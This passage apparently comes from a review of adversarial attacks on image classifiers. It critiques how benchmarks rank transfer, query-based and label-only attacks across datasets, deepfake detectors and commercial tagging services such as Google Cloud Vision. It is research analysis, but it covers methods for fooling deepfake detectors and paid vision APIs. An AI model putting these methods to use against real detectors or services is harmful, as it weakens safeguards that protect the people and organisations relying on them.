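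Researchers also repeat benchmarks on new datasets. For example, they might move a comparison from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and train both surrogates and targets on CIFAR-10. The attacker's data then match the target's, but the images are smaller, there are fewer classes and the networks are different. These differences can affect all attacks, including those that only query the target.

The attacked pictures can also be unlike anything in the target's training data, as when a deepfake detector trained on one set of videos classifies faces from another. This too can affect every attack, partly because the target makes more mistakes on such pictures even without an attack.

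### How far the attacker's data overlap with the target's

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data. Overlap is complete when both datasets come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of pictures and the same labels, even if they share no individual pictures. It is partial when the kinds of pictures or the labels coincide to some extent. For example, ImageNet and CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, contain similar pictures of goldfinches, but ImageNet has one goldfinch class while CUB-200 separates American from European goldfinches. There is no overlap when the datasets share neither kinds of pictures nor labels.

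The survey classifies a ready-made surrogate by how much its training data overlap with the target's, even if the attacker never sees the surrogate's data. In this classification, nearly 60 transfer attacks use ready-made surrogates with complete overlap, 13 use surrogates with no overlap, and four of those 13 also use surrogates with partial overlap. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data with partial or no overlap, although such data are easy to collect from the internet.

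They consider the category without overlap the closest to commercial services, whose training data are usually secret. But a company's private collection may well include ImageNet or many similar photographs, so a successful attack on such a service does not show that the attack works without overlap.

According to the survey, attacks do better with partial overlap than with none, and removing a high overlap can greatly reduce their success. Neither finding shows whether the ranking of the attacks stays the same as the overlap changes.

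### Attacking features instead of labels

An ordinary transfer attack raises the surrogate's loss $L(f(x'), y)$, so the true label $y$ must be one of the surrogate's labels. An ImageNet network, for example, has no output for "American goldfinch". The attacker could use the surrogate's predicted label instead, but changing that prediction from "goldfinch" to "junco" may have little effect on a classifier with other classes.

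A feature attack avoids labels altogether. Let $h(x)$ be the output of one of the surrogate's intermediate layers. The attacker looks for a perturbation that changes this output as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how different two sets of features are. The early layers of most image networks respond to edges, colours and textures, and networks trained on different photographs tend to learn similar ones. A perturbation that disrupts them in the surrogate may therefore disrupt them in the target, whose later layers then work from bad input. Success isn't guaranteed, since the later layers may ignore the particular features that changed. The attack also gives no control over the wrong label, so this basic form is untargeted.

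*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIA, which trains a generator on ImageNet to produce perturbations that disrupt low-level features, rather than optimising each picture separately. The attacker can then run the generator on a picture from any domain without knowing the target's task. Two variants are designed to narrow the gap between ImageNet and the target, one by changing the data and the other by changing the surrogate.

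Zhang and colleagues report that their methods beat the best earlier ones by an average of up to 7.71% on coarse-grained tasks, which separate broad categories, and up to 25.91% on fine-grained tasks, which separate similar categories such as species. These are the largest of several average gains, so a typical gain is smaller. A gain can also be larger because the earlier methods did worse.

BIA performs much worse when the surrogate and target are trained on the same data. In the standard test of Fenaux and colleagues, which used undefended networks, it ranked eighth of nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that how transfer attacks rank depends on data overlap, but the evidence is indirect because several of the attacks that beat BIA are newer. A direct test would be to craft adversarial images with BIA, VNI-FGSM and OPS on one ImageNet surrogate and try them on both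 an ImageNet classifier and a bird classifier.

### Hybrid attacks with unrelated pictures

A hybrid attack can check its progress with queries, so mismatched data should harm it less. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump try random directions around the picture, and most directions are useless. To make the choice less random, Liu and colleagues' method computes gradients on auxiliary pictures with a reference network and uses an explanation method to pick out the parts that matter to that network's decisions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to compress these gradients. The attack then draws random directions in the compressed space and decodes them into pixel changes.

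One target was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CUB-200. Ordinary HopSkipJump needed a median $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.81 to fool it. The table gives the median after adding the compressed search with different auxiliary pictures.

| Auxiliary pictures | Median perturbation |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary HopSkipJump) | 1.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.58 |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 0.64 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.75 |
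| Stanford Cars | 0.79 |

Using pictures of faces as auxiliary data more than halved the perturbation needed to fool a bird classifier. The small differences between the auxiliary sets are less certain. When Liu and colleagues used 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 ImageNet pictures, the medians were 0.72, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.58, respectively. More pictures should not make the attack worse, so the rise to 0.79 suggests that differences of this size can be noise.

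In another test, they varied the share of bird classes in the auxiliary pictures from 0% to 30%. The attack was stronger with more bird classes, but it beat ordinary HopSkipJump even with none. The 0% setting may not count as no overlap in Suya and colleagues' sense, because the reference network's training data count too. That network was a DenseNet-121, and pretrained versions are usually trained on all of ImageNet, including its bird classes.

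Many specialised classifiers start from ImageNet weights, which creates another hidden overlap, but this does not seem to explain the gain here. The compressed search reduced HopSkipJump's median by 69% (from 2.64 to 0.82) on a bird classifier that started from ImageNet weights and by 68% on the one trained from scratch.

### Repeating a comparison on another dataset

Fenaux and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the dataset. In their standard test, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings of the nine transfer attacks agree on the order of 25 of the 36 pairs (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.39). LGV and AutoAttack rank much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while OPS ranks higher.

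The dataset may not be why the two rankings disagreed, because the budgets also differed and the attacks did not share a surrogate. The rankings agreed much more closely when every attack used the same defended surrogate against defended targets.

In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) compared query attacks across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They tested SimBA, which uses scores, and HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, which use only labels, on 12 networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. On each dataset, they chose 1,000 pictures that every network labelled correctly and measured how much noise each attack needed.

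HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack needed much less noise on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, whereas SimBA needed more. Juraev and colleagues conclude that the two label-only attacks depend strongly on image size and that SimBA depends on the number of classes. An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 color values), while a CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 color values).

There is a good reason for image size to matter to HopSkipJump. At the boundary between two labels, the attack adds $B$ random changes to the picture, one at a time, and uses the returned labels to estimate which direction leads into the wrong label. If the boundary is nearly flat and $B$ is much smaller than the number of pixel values $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is about

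$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} .$$

With 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.14 for a CIFAR image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. The ImageNet image needs 49 times as many queries, about 4,900, for an estimate as good as the CIFAR one.

Part of the effect may also come from the limits on the attacks. Juraev and colleagues stopped HopSkipJump after 20 iterations and the Boundary Attack after 1,000. On large pictures, both may have stopped further from the best perturbation they could find than on small ones.

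Their explanation for SimBA's result is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes lie close together, so a small change is enough to reach a neighbouring class. With ten classes, the nearest wrong label is further away. But closely spaced classes should help any untargeted attack on ImageNet, including HopSkipJump. If the explanation is right, the larger images must have hurt HopSkipJump more than the extra classes helped it.

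ImageNet and CIFAR differ in both image size and class count, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a better way to isolate the effect of class count because their images are the same size, although the networks were also much less accurate on CIFAR-100 (64% to 79%) than on CIFAR-10 (90% to 95%). Retraining the networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, while keeping all 1,000 classes, could isolate the effect of image size.

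The noise measure, one minus the structural similarity index, also may not be comparable between datasets. The index compares small windows of two pictures, and a window of fixed size covers far more of a CIFAR picture than of an ImageNet picture. Comparing attacks within a dataset is safer. On ImageNet, SimBA needed the least noise on five of eight networks of varied design and HopSkipJump on the other three, although the two were almost tied on one of those three, MobileNet-V2 (0.028 and 0.029). The best attack can therefore differ between networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR, the ranking shifts in favour of the label-only attacks over SimBA.

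### The low-rank attacks on birds and cars

Liu and colleagues also ran three label-only attacks on several datasets, with and without the compressed search. One of these, RamBoAttack, changes blocks of the picture to avoid getting stuck in poor solutions. Each table cell gives the median $\ell_2$ perturbation for the ordinary attack, then for its low-rank version, which uses the compressed search. A smaller perturbation is better for the attacker.

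| Target | HopSkipJump | RamBoAttack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 1.63 / 1.07 | 1.88 / 1.10 | 5.57 / 1.71 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 / 1.40 | 2.05 / 1.32 | 5.32 / 2.46 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 / 0.82 | 2.53 / 1.04 | 3.05 / 0.55 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 / 2.51 | 2.73 / 1.79 | 3.09 / 2.23 |

Of the ordinary attacks, Sign-OPT is last on every target, and the other two are always fairly close. But low-rank Sign-OPT is the weakest low-rank attack on both ImageNet networks and the strongest on CUB-200, where the order of the low-rank attacks is the reverse of that on the ImageNet EfficientNet.

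Chance is unlikely to explain these results, even though each target was tested on only 100 pictures. With a perturbation limit of 2, low-rank Sign-OPT reduced the ViT's accuracy to 46%, compared with 20% for HopSkipJump and 19% for RamBoAttack. It reduced the bird classifier's accuracy to 7%, compared with 20% for HopSkipJump and 28% for RamBoAttack. The standard error of each figure is at most five points. The four explanation methods also gave nearly the same results, although they were tested on the same pictures.

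The evidence that the dataset caused the reversal is weaker, because the architecture also changed. The ImageNet targets were a ViT and an EfficientNet, while the bird classifier was a ResNet-50. Running the attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, birds and cars would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture.

Liu and colleagues explain the large gains on birds by the low rank of the perturbations. Their argument starts from a linear approximation of the network. If $m$ is the margin between the true class $y$ and its closest rival $k$, the smallest perturbation that closes the margin is

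$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad w = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x).$$

This perturbation is a combination of the gradients of two class scores. For a given picture, all such combinations lie in a space with at most one dimension per class, which for CUB-200 means at most 200 dimensions, compared with 150,528 pixel values. But the gradients change from picture to picture, so this does not prove that one small space will work for all pictures.

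Liu and colleagues also measured how white-box attacks changed the singular values of images, which describe how much each main pattern contributes to an image. About 80% of the relative changes were close to zero on the bird dataset CUB-200, compared with about 70% on ImageNet. They suggest that a bird classifier relies on a narrow set of features, so perturbations against it are more alike and easier to compress.

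The results on cars count against this explanation. Stanford Cars has 196 classes and is also a narrow, fine-grained task, yet the compressed search reduced HopSkipJump's median perturbation by only 15% there, compared with 69% on birds. Neither the number of classes nor the narrowness of the task can explain the difference by itself.

### Deepfake detectors and unfamiliar faces

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors that classify a face as genuine or fake. They compared attacks made on the target detector itself with attacks made on a different detector, using pictures from two datasets. All the surrogates and targets were trained on the same data, from FaceForensics++. The other dataset, Celeb-DF-v2, only supplied pictures to attack. They describe the change of dataset as a mismatch between attacker and defender, but it tests unfamiliar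 pictures, not surrogates trained on different data from their targets.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, each with a perturbation budget of 9/255. FPBA is aimed at deepfake detectors and also alters the image's frequencies. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the detectors.

| Attack | FaceForensics++, same network | FaceForensics++, other network | Celeb-DF-v2, same network | Celeb-DF-v2, other network |
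|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 89.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 59.9 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 49.2 |

PGD has the highest success rate in every column. FPBA and FGSM swap ranks only when the pictures are unfamiliar and the attacker has the target network itself, and they differ there by 2.9 points. The order is the same in the two black-box columns. Unfamiliar pictures therefore lowered the success rates without clearly changing the ranking, but three attacks are too few to show that rankings are stable in general.

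The rates on Celeb-DF-v2 are also hard to interpret, since FPBA and FGSM succeed on between 45.5% and 51.5% of the pictures, and a detector that guessed at random would be wrong on half. Even without an attack, the detectors were much worse on this dataset. Their average AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher fake score than a random genuine picture, fell from 95.4% to 79.8%. If the scores of fake and genuine pictures follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to error rates of about 12% and 28% at the best threshold. Serrano and colleagues count every picture that the detector gets wrong after the attack as a success, so the successes may include some errors that the detector also made without the attack.

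On Celeb-DF-v2, all three attacks did slightly better with pictures made on another network than with full access to the target. White-box PGD fell from 99.6% to 65.1%, although it should remain strong on unfamiliar pictures because it still has the target's own gradients. Serrano and colleagues do not explain this, and the result needs checking before anyone attributes the whole fall to the data.

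### Adversarial training on the same detectors

Adversarial training changed the order of the attacks on FaceForensics++. PGD was the strongest attack on the undefended detectors, but on detectors trained against PGD it succeeded on fewer than 1% of the pictures, while FGSM and FPBA averaged about 31% and 30%. When detectors were trained against FGSM or FPBA, the attack used in training was likewise the weakest, and PGD was the strongest. A benchmark that includes one of these defended targets would partly measure whether its attacks resemble the one used in training.

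The ranking of the defences also changed. Serrano and colleagues compared nine forms of training, some with one attack and others with several attacks or surrogates. On FaceForensics++, the best defence against adversarial images made on other networks combined all attacks and surrogates, and it reduced the average success rate from 68.7% to 6.2%. On Celeb-DF-v2, the same defence left the rate at 57.0%, slightly above the 55.8% without any defence. Training against FPBA alone ranked last of the nine on FaceForensics++ but second on Celeb-DF-v2, and the two rankings are almost unrelated overall ($\tau$ = −0.06).

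When the attacker used the target's own architecture on Celeb-DF-v2, seven of the nine defences did worse than no defence. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the perturbations in their training pictures. The adversarially trained detectors they report had AUCs between 81.7% and 82.9% on Celeb-DF-v2, slightly above the original 79.8%, so these detectors do not seem to have become worse at telling real faces from fake ones in clean pictures. But AUC does not depend on the detector's threshold, so a detector could make more errors while its AUC improved if training moved its scores relative to that threshold.

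The study also reports the relative reduction in success, which sometimes implies the opposite direction of change from the average success rate, probably because it averages ratios. Suppose training raises an attack's success from 10% to 20% on one detector and lowers it from 90% to 60% on another. The average success falls from 50% to 40%, but the average relative reduction is −33%, which looks like a loss of robustness. The comparisons above use the success rates.

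All the attack images, including those used against defended detectors, came from undefended networks. Attacks made on defended surrogates usually work better against defended targets, so these tests probably overstate how well the defences work. For example, the 1.1% success rate against detectors trained on all three attacks is probably too low. Serrano and colleagues call this test the white-box case, but the attacker had the original detector, not the retrained one.

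### Why stable ImageNet samples are not enough

Zheng and colleagues test query attacks on one ImageNet picture per class. A different choice of pictures might produce a different ranking, which researchers can check by repeating the test on other samples of one picture per class.

Such a check cannot show that the ranking would hold on another dataset. The measured success of attack $A$ on dataset $D$ is

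$$\hat s_A(D) = s_A(D) + e,$$

where $s_A(D)$ is the success rate over all pictures of that kind and $e$ is the error from testing only some of them. New samples from ImageNet change $e$. Moving to birds or small pictures changes $s_A(D)$ itself. Every ImageNet sample has the same 1,000 labels, the same picture size after preprocessing and the same targets, so comparing samples cannot reveal what happens when these change. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, whereas the accuracy left by low-rank Sign-OPT was 39 points lower on the bird classifier than on the ImageNet ViT.

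Zheng and colleagues find that a range of query attacks need more queries on images far from the target's decision boundary. A dataset with more such images would make all of these attacks look weaker, possibly without changing their ranking.

Whether the order changes depends on how many queries each attack needs on easy and hard pictures. For example, attack A might need 100 queries on easy pictures, which are near the boundary, and 2,000 on hard ones, which are far from it, while attack B needs 300 and 1,000. If 90% of the pictures are easy, A averages 290 queries and B averages 370. If only half are easy, A averages 1,050 and B averages 650, so the order reverses. If A needed fewer queries on both kinds, it would rank first on every mixture. Benchmarks could report results separately for easy and hard pictures to show whether a ranking depends on the mixture.

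## Classifiers that return only labels or a few scores

The query attacks described so far receive either a score for every class or a single label. Many deployed classifiers return something in between, such as scores for the few highest-scoring classes. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely format for a commercial service, but only one of the 164 attacks in their survey was explicitly designed for it.

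### One prediction in four formats

Suppose a ten-class network receives a photograph of a cat and computes these probabilities: cat 0.60, dog 0.20, frog 0.08, deer 0.05, horse 0.03, bird 0.02, truck 0.01, car 0.005, ship 0.003 and aeroplane 0.002. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the margin between "cat" and the next most probable class. An attacker who wants the label "ship" tries to raise that class's probability. The table shows what the attacker can learn about these two quantities from each output format.

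| Output | Answer | Margin of "cat" | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | all ten probabilities | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| Top three | cat 0.60, dog 0.20, frog 0.08 | 0.40 | at most 0.08 |
| Top score | cat 0.60 | between 0.20 and 0.56 | at most 0.40 |
| Label only | cat | above 0 | below 0.50 |

Returning only the top few scores does little to hinder untargeted attacks. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a loss that compares the top class with its strongest competitor is widely used. An attacker needs only two scores to compute it. An attacker who sees only the top score can still lower the probability of the original class, such as "cat", because the classifier returns that probability until the label changes.

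Suya and colleagues conclude that full-score attacks carry over directly when any wrong label will do, because most of them need only the true class's score. However, attacks that use the margin, such as Square Attack, lose information when the classifier returns a single score. Suppose the true class is "cat" and its margin over "dog" is 0.40. One change moves "cat" to 0.55 and "dog" to 0.10, while another moves them to 0.58 and 0.35. An attacker who sees only the top score prefers the first change, even though it raises the margin to 0.45. An attacker who can compute the margin prefers the second, which reduces it to 0.23.

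Returning only the top three scores hinders targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones. Suppose an attacker starts from the cat photograph and makes a change that raises the score for "ship" from 0.003 to 0.004. With all the scores, the attacker can see the improvement, but the top three may stay the same, leaving the attacker unable to tell that the change helped.

A label-only target returns neither quantity, so the search has to stay near the boundary between two classes (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025).

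### Starting from the wanted class

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, solved the problem of the missing class with a partial-information attack. To get the cat classified as a "ship", the attack starts from a photograph of a ship, so the wanted class is in the returned list from the first query. It then moves the picture towards the cat in two alternating steps.

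The first step shrinks the permitted distance from the original as far as the list allows. If $\Pi_{\epsilon'}$ clips a picture to within $\epsilon'$ of the original, and the target returns $k$ classes, the new distance is

$$\epsilon_t = \min \epsilon' \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{rank}\big(\text{ship} \mid \Pi_{\epsilon'}(x'_{t-1})\big) \le k .$$

The second step raises the probability of "ship" within that distance, using NES to estimate gradients from the returned score, so that the distance can be reduced again. The attack succeeds once the picture is within the budget and "ship" is the top label. With $k = 1$, "ship" has to remain the top label throughout.

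Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the method to targets that return labels without scores. The attacker adds small random noise to many copies of the picture and averages how highly the target ranks "ship" across them. A picture that keeps the label under noise is probably further inside the "ship" region, so this average can replace the missing score.

The experiments used targeted attacks on an ImageNet Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. In the two restricted formats, the classifier returned only its top class.

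| Output | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The restrictions affected the number of queries far more than the success rate. The difference between 93.6% and 90% could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the label-only rate is three percentage points. But the label-only attack needed about 54 times as many queries as the attack with one score.

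The noise test accounts for nearly all of that factor. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies to replace each score, so every gradient estimate took 50 times as many queries. Both attacks therefore took a similar number of gradient steps, and the label-only attack needed 2.7 million queries mainly because it replaced scores this way. Another label-only attack could need far fewer queries.

### More information, fewer successes

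Suya and colleagues compared three targeted attacks, with up to 100,000 queries, on a classifier that returned only its top label and that label's score. The attacks were their own adaptation of Square Attack, the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and SignFlip, which used only the label.

The adapted Square Attack also starts from a picture of the wanted class and gradually reduces its distance from the original. The older attack reduces the distance when its loss passes a fixed threshold, but this rule made Square Attack less effective. Suya and colleagues therefore started with a threshold of 1 and halved it whenever ten consecutive iterations failed to find a useful picture at a reduced distance.

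With this change, Square Attack clearly beat the older method as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts, even though it used less information.

This cannot mean that the score is harmful, because an attacker can always discard it. Let $S^*(Q)$ be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with $Q$ queries in a given format. Every attack that works with less information also works with more, so

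$$S^*_{\text{label}}(Q) \le S^*_{\text{top-1 score}}(Q) \le S^*_{\text{top-3}}(Q) \le S^*_{\text{full}}(Q).$$

When a measured result reverses this order, the attack with more information is using it badly. Evaluations of attacks that use scores therefore need label-only attacks as a baseline. Without SignFlip, the experiment would have shown a new attack beating the only earlier one designed for this format, and the adapted Square Attack would have looked strong.

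Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of the pictures within 10,000 queries, while full-score attacks succeeded on nearly all of them. The best possible attack using one score must do at least as well as the label-only attack, but nobody knows how much better it could do. Suya and colleagues suggest adding the score to a label-only attack, though their preliminary attempts indicated that this is not straightforward.

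Some of the reported success rates are hard to reconcile. Suya and colleagues give a rate of over 30% for the adapted Square Attack without saying how many queries it took. If that is the rate at the 100,000-query limit, the older attack must have scored lower. Yet the older attack succeeded on at least 46% of the pictures within 50,000 queries in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Different pictures, networks or code could explain the gap, but the three attacks should be rerun under the original conditions before anyone relies on the size of SignFlip's lead.

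### Equal access to surrogates

A comparison can also favour a new attack if the other attacks don't have access to the same resources. ODS-RGF, from *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), uses surrogate models to choose query directions that change the target's outputs in diverse ways. In the original comparison, Square Attack had no access to surrogates.

Suya and colleagues' Hybrid-Square combines a transfer attack with Square Attack. Using the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF, it needed 117 queries on average, while ODS-RGF needed 1,242 and also failed on 2.3% of the images. An earlier paper had combined transfer and query attacks in this way before ODS-RGF appeared.

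A rough calculation shows where the saving comes from. If a share $t$ of the pictures fools the target at the first attempt, and Square Attack needs $m$ queries on average for each of the others, then

$$\text{average queries} \approx 1 + (1-t)\,m .$$

If $m = 2{,}317$, Square Attack's average without surrogates, then an overall average of 117 means that Square Attack ran on only about 5% of the pictures. The share would be smaller if those pictures were harder than average, and larger if the failed transfer attempt gave Square Attack a better start. Either way, most of the saving probably came from the transfer attack.

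The experiment therefore shows that ODS-RGF, as published, makes poor use of four good surrogates. It does not show that Square Attack searches better than ODS-RGF, because a transfer attack could be run before ODS-RGF too. If that attack also failed on 5% of the pictures, and each of these needed ODS-RGF's usual 1,242 queries, the average would be about 63 queries, lower than Hybrid-Square's.

Hybrid-Square's advantage also depends on those surrogates. *Diversity can be Transferred* reports that ODS works even when the surrogates come from a different dataset, where plain transfer usually succeeds less often. If transfer fooled the target on only 20% of the pictures, the formula would give Hybrid-Square an average of about 1,850 queries. ODS-RGF might then need fewer, depending on how many queries the mismatch added.

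The baselines in a fair comparison should include both existing attacks that use less information, run as published, and versions of those attacks that use any extra scores or surrogates the new attack receives.

### Has the gap closed?

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies targeted attacks on classifiers that return only labels. The attack starts from one or more reference pictures of the wanted class. It rotates, crops or recolours a reference, or adds noise to it, then records a plus or minus sign for each pixel value, depending on whether it is higher or lower than in the original picture being attacked. These signs give a direction in which every pixel value changes by the same amount. One query tests whether the classifier gives the wanted label to a picture along that direction. If it does, the attack uses RayS's search, which flips the signs of blocks of pixels, to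 find a picture closer to the original.

Yuan and colleagues compared it with five other label-only attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. Two of them, Bounce and Tangent Attack, use the geometry of the boundary between classes. The budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries |
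|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 31.3 | 81.0 | 40.2 | 5.7 |
| Bounce | 10.8 | 69.5 | 29.0 | 1.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7 | 51.8 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| RayS | 14.1 | 38.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Sign-OPT | 0.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

GuidedRay leads in every column, but the ranking of the other attacks varies. On CIFAR-10, RayS is second at 1,000 queries but fifth at 5,000. Bounce beats HopSkipJump by almost 18 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 6.5 on ImageNet. Because of a floor effect, Bounce, HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack differ by at most one image in a thousand on the adversarially trained network.

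RayS scored zero on ImageNet partly because it starts from the original picture and a fixed direction, while the other attacks receive a reference picture. To test the effect of this difference, Yuan and colleagues gave RayS the same reference picture on CIFAR-100, and they report that GuidedRay kept a clear advantage.

The number of references matters more than the choice among the best attacks. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% with one reference to 57.9% with three and 77.4% with 30. HopSkipJump's 35.5% was measured with a single reference, so comparing it with the 77.4% would repeat the mistake of the ODS-RGF comparison. With 30 references, HopSkipJump could at least start from the most promising one.

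These results do not show that the gap to full-score attacks has closed. The ImageNet budget of 0.2 lets each pixel value move by 51 out of 255, four times as far as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Even with this larger budget, GuidedRay with one reference succeeds on only 40.2% of the pictures. That figure can't be compared with the 20% that Suya and colleagues measured, because they allowed twice as many queries and probably a much smaller perturbation. Running GuidedRay, the adapted Square Attack and an ordinary full-score attack on one network, with a budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, would measure the gap directly.

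*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves label-only attacks but does not test targeted ones. Its attack uses the frequencies in the original image to choose a starting direction, which takes no queries. On a ResNet-50, the median distance to a wrong label along that direction was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's starting direction, so an untargeted attack can begin close to a typical perturbation budget. The starting direction does not favour any particular wrong label, so a targeted attack would still need to find its class.

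Scores can also improve an attack built on label-only methods. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds gradient estimates from the target's probabilities to the curved search path of a label-only attack. The attack is called "top-K" because it aims to replace all of the $K$ highest predictions. It needs the probabilities of all classes, so it is not designed for targets that return only a short list.

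Parts of this design might still work with fewer scores. GSBA^K first follows the target class's probability from the original picture to the class boundary, which is impossible if the classifier doesn't return that class's score. In an ordinary targeted attack, however, the target class and its closest rival are the two most likely classes at the boundary, so a classifier that returns the top two scores would include both. An attacker could reach the boundary from a picture of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues did, and use the scores only from there. Reza and colleagues did not test this, but it is one way to give a label-only attack the extra information that the adapted Square Attack used poorly.

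## Commercial image-labelling services

Google Cloud Vision returns a short list of tags for any photograph a customer sends. It resembles classifiers that return only a few scores, but the usual success rate doesn't fit it because a list of tags can be partly right. Researchers who attacked the service therefore had to define success themselves, and their definitions differed.

### Tags instead of classes

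An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 known labels. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's service in 2018, it had several thousand labels and no public list of them. It returned a varying number of labels for each image, up to ten. Each came with a "confidence score" that seemed to be neither a probability nor a logit, the raw output that a network converts into probabilities.

For one altered picture, the service returned nine tags, including "dog" (91%), "dog like mammal" (87%), "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%). The nine scores add up to 634%, so they can't be the probabilities of competing classes. Several tags can also be correct at once, since every dog is a dog-like mammal and a photograph can show both a dog and snow. The margin that many query attacks follow therefore means little here, because pushing "dog" below "dog like mammal" only changes the order of two correct tags.

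For the same reason, the tag a benchmark expects may not come first even without an attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a baseball for which Amazon's Rekognition returned "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). The usual definition would count this as an error.

Tests on these services also cost money, which keeps them small. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that price, testing one attack on 50 images with 5,000 queries each costs up to $375, and some older attacks could cost $150 for a single image.

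### What counted as a success

Ilyas and colleagues used their partial-information method to alter a photograph of skiers until the service's top tag was "dog", the tag they had chosen. This single demonstration does not give a success rate.

Guo and colleagues tried to remove the original photograph's three highest-scoring tags. Their attack, SimBA, adds or subtracts small random patterns and keeps a change if it lowers the highest score among those three tags. They compared it with LFBA, a version of the Boundary Attack that uses only smooth, low-frequency changes. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) uses the same criterion for its attack, PPBA, which also searches among low-frequency patterns but favours the kinds of step that have worked before.

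*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* counted an attack as successful whenever the top tag changed. Its hybrid attack, BASES, used 20 surrogates.

| Attack | Criterion | Photographs | Limit on the change | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-information | Chosen tag comes first | 1 | 25.5/255 | one success | not given |
| SimBA | Original top three gone | 50 | none stated | 70% | up to 5,000 |
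| LFBA | Original top three gone | 50 | largest $\ell_2$ change in a successful SimBA run | 25% | up to 5,000 |
| PPBA | Original top three gone | 50 | 16/255 | 84% | 314 on average, successes only |
| BASES | Top tag changed | 100 | 12/255 | 91% | 2.9 on average |

Only SimBA and LFBA were compared in the same experiment. The 45-point difference is about five standard errors, so chance does not explain it. But SimBA used the scores, while LFBA needs only labels and moves slowly towards the original picture. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, LFBA took 30,000 queries on average, so a limit of 5,000 stops it early. The result shows that SimBA is better when queries are few, but not which attack would do better with more.

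PPBA and SimBA had the same criterion, but their success rates don't show which attack is better. They correspond to 42 and 35 successes out of 50, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors, and the tests used different photographs and perturbation limits. Changing the limit reversed the order in Li and colleagues' own ImageNet tests. On a ResNet-50, a low-frequency version of SimBA was slightly ahead of PPBA under an $\ell_2$ limit (87.0% against 84.8%), but PPBA led under an $\ell_\infty$ limit (96.6% against 88.4%).

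PPBA's average of 314 queries also leaves out the eight photographs on which it failed. If the attack stopped after 2,000 queries on each of these, as it did on ImageNet, the average over all 50 photographs would be about 584.

### One photograph under three criteria

Suppose a service tags a photograph of a dog on a beach as "dog" (95%), "mammal" (92%), "carnivore" (88%), "beach" (76%) and "sand" (70%). An attacker wants the service to return the tag "boat". The table scores three invented responses to altered versions of the photograph.

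| Tags after the attack | "Boat" comes first | Original top three gone | Top tag changed |
|---|---|---|---|
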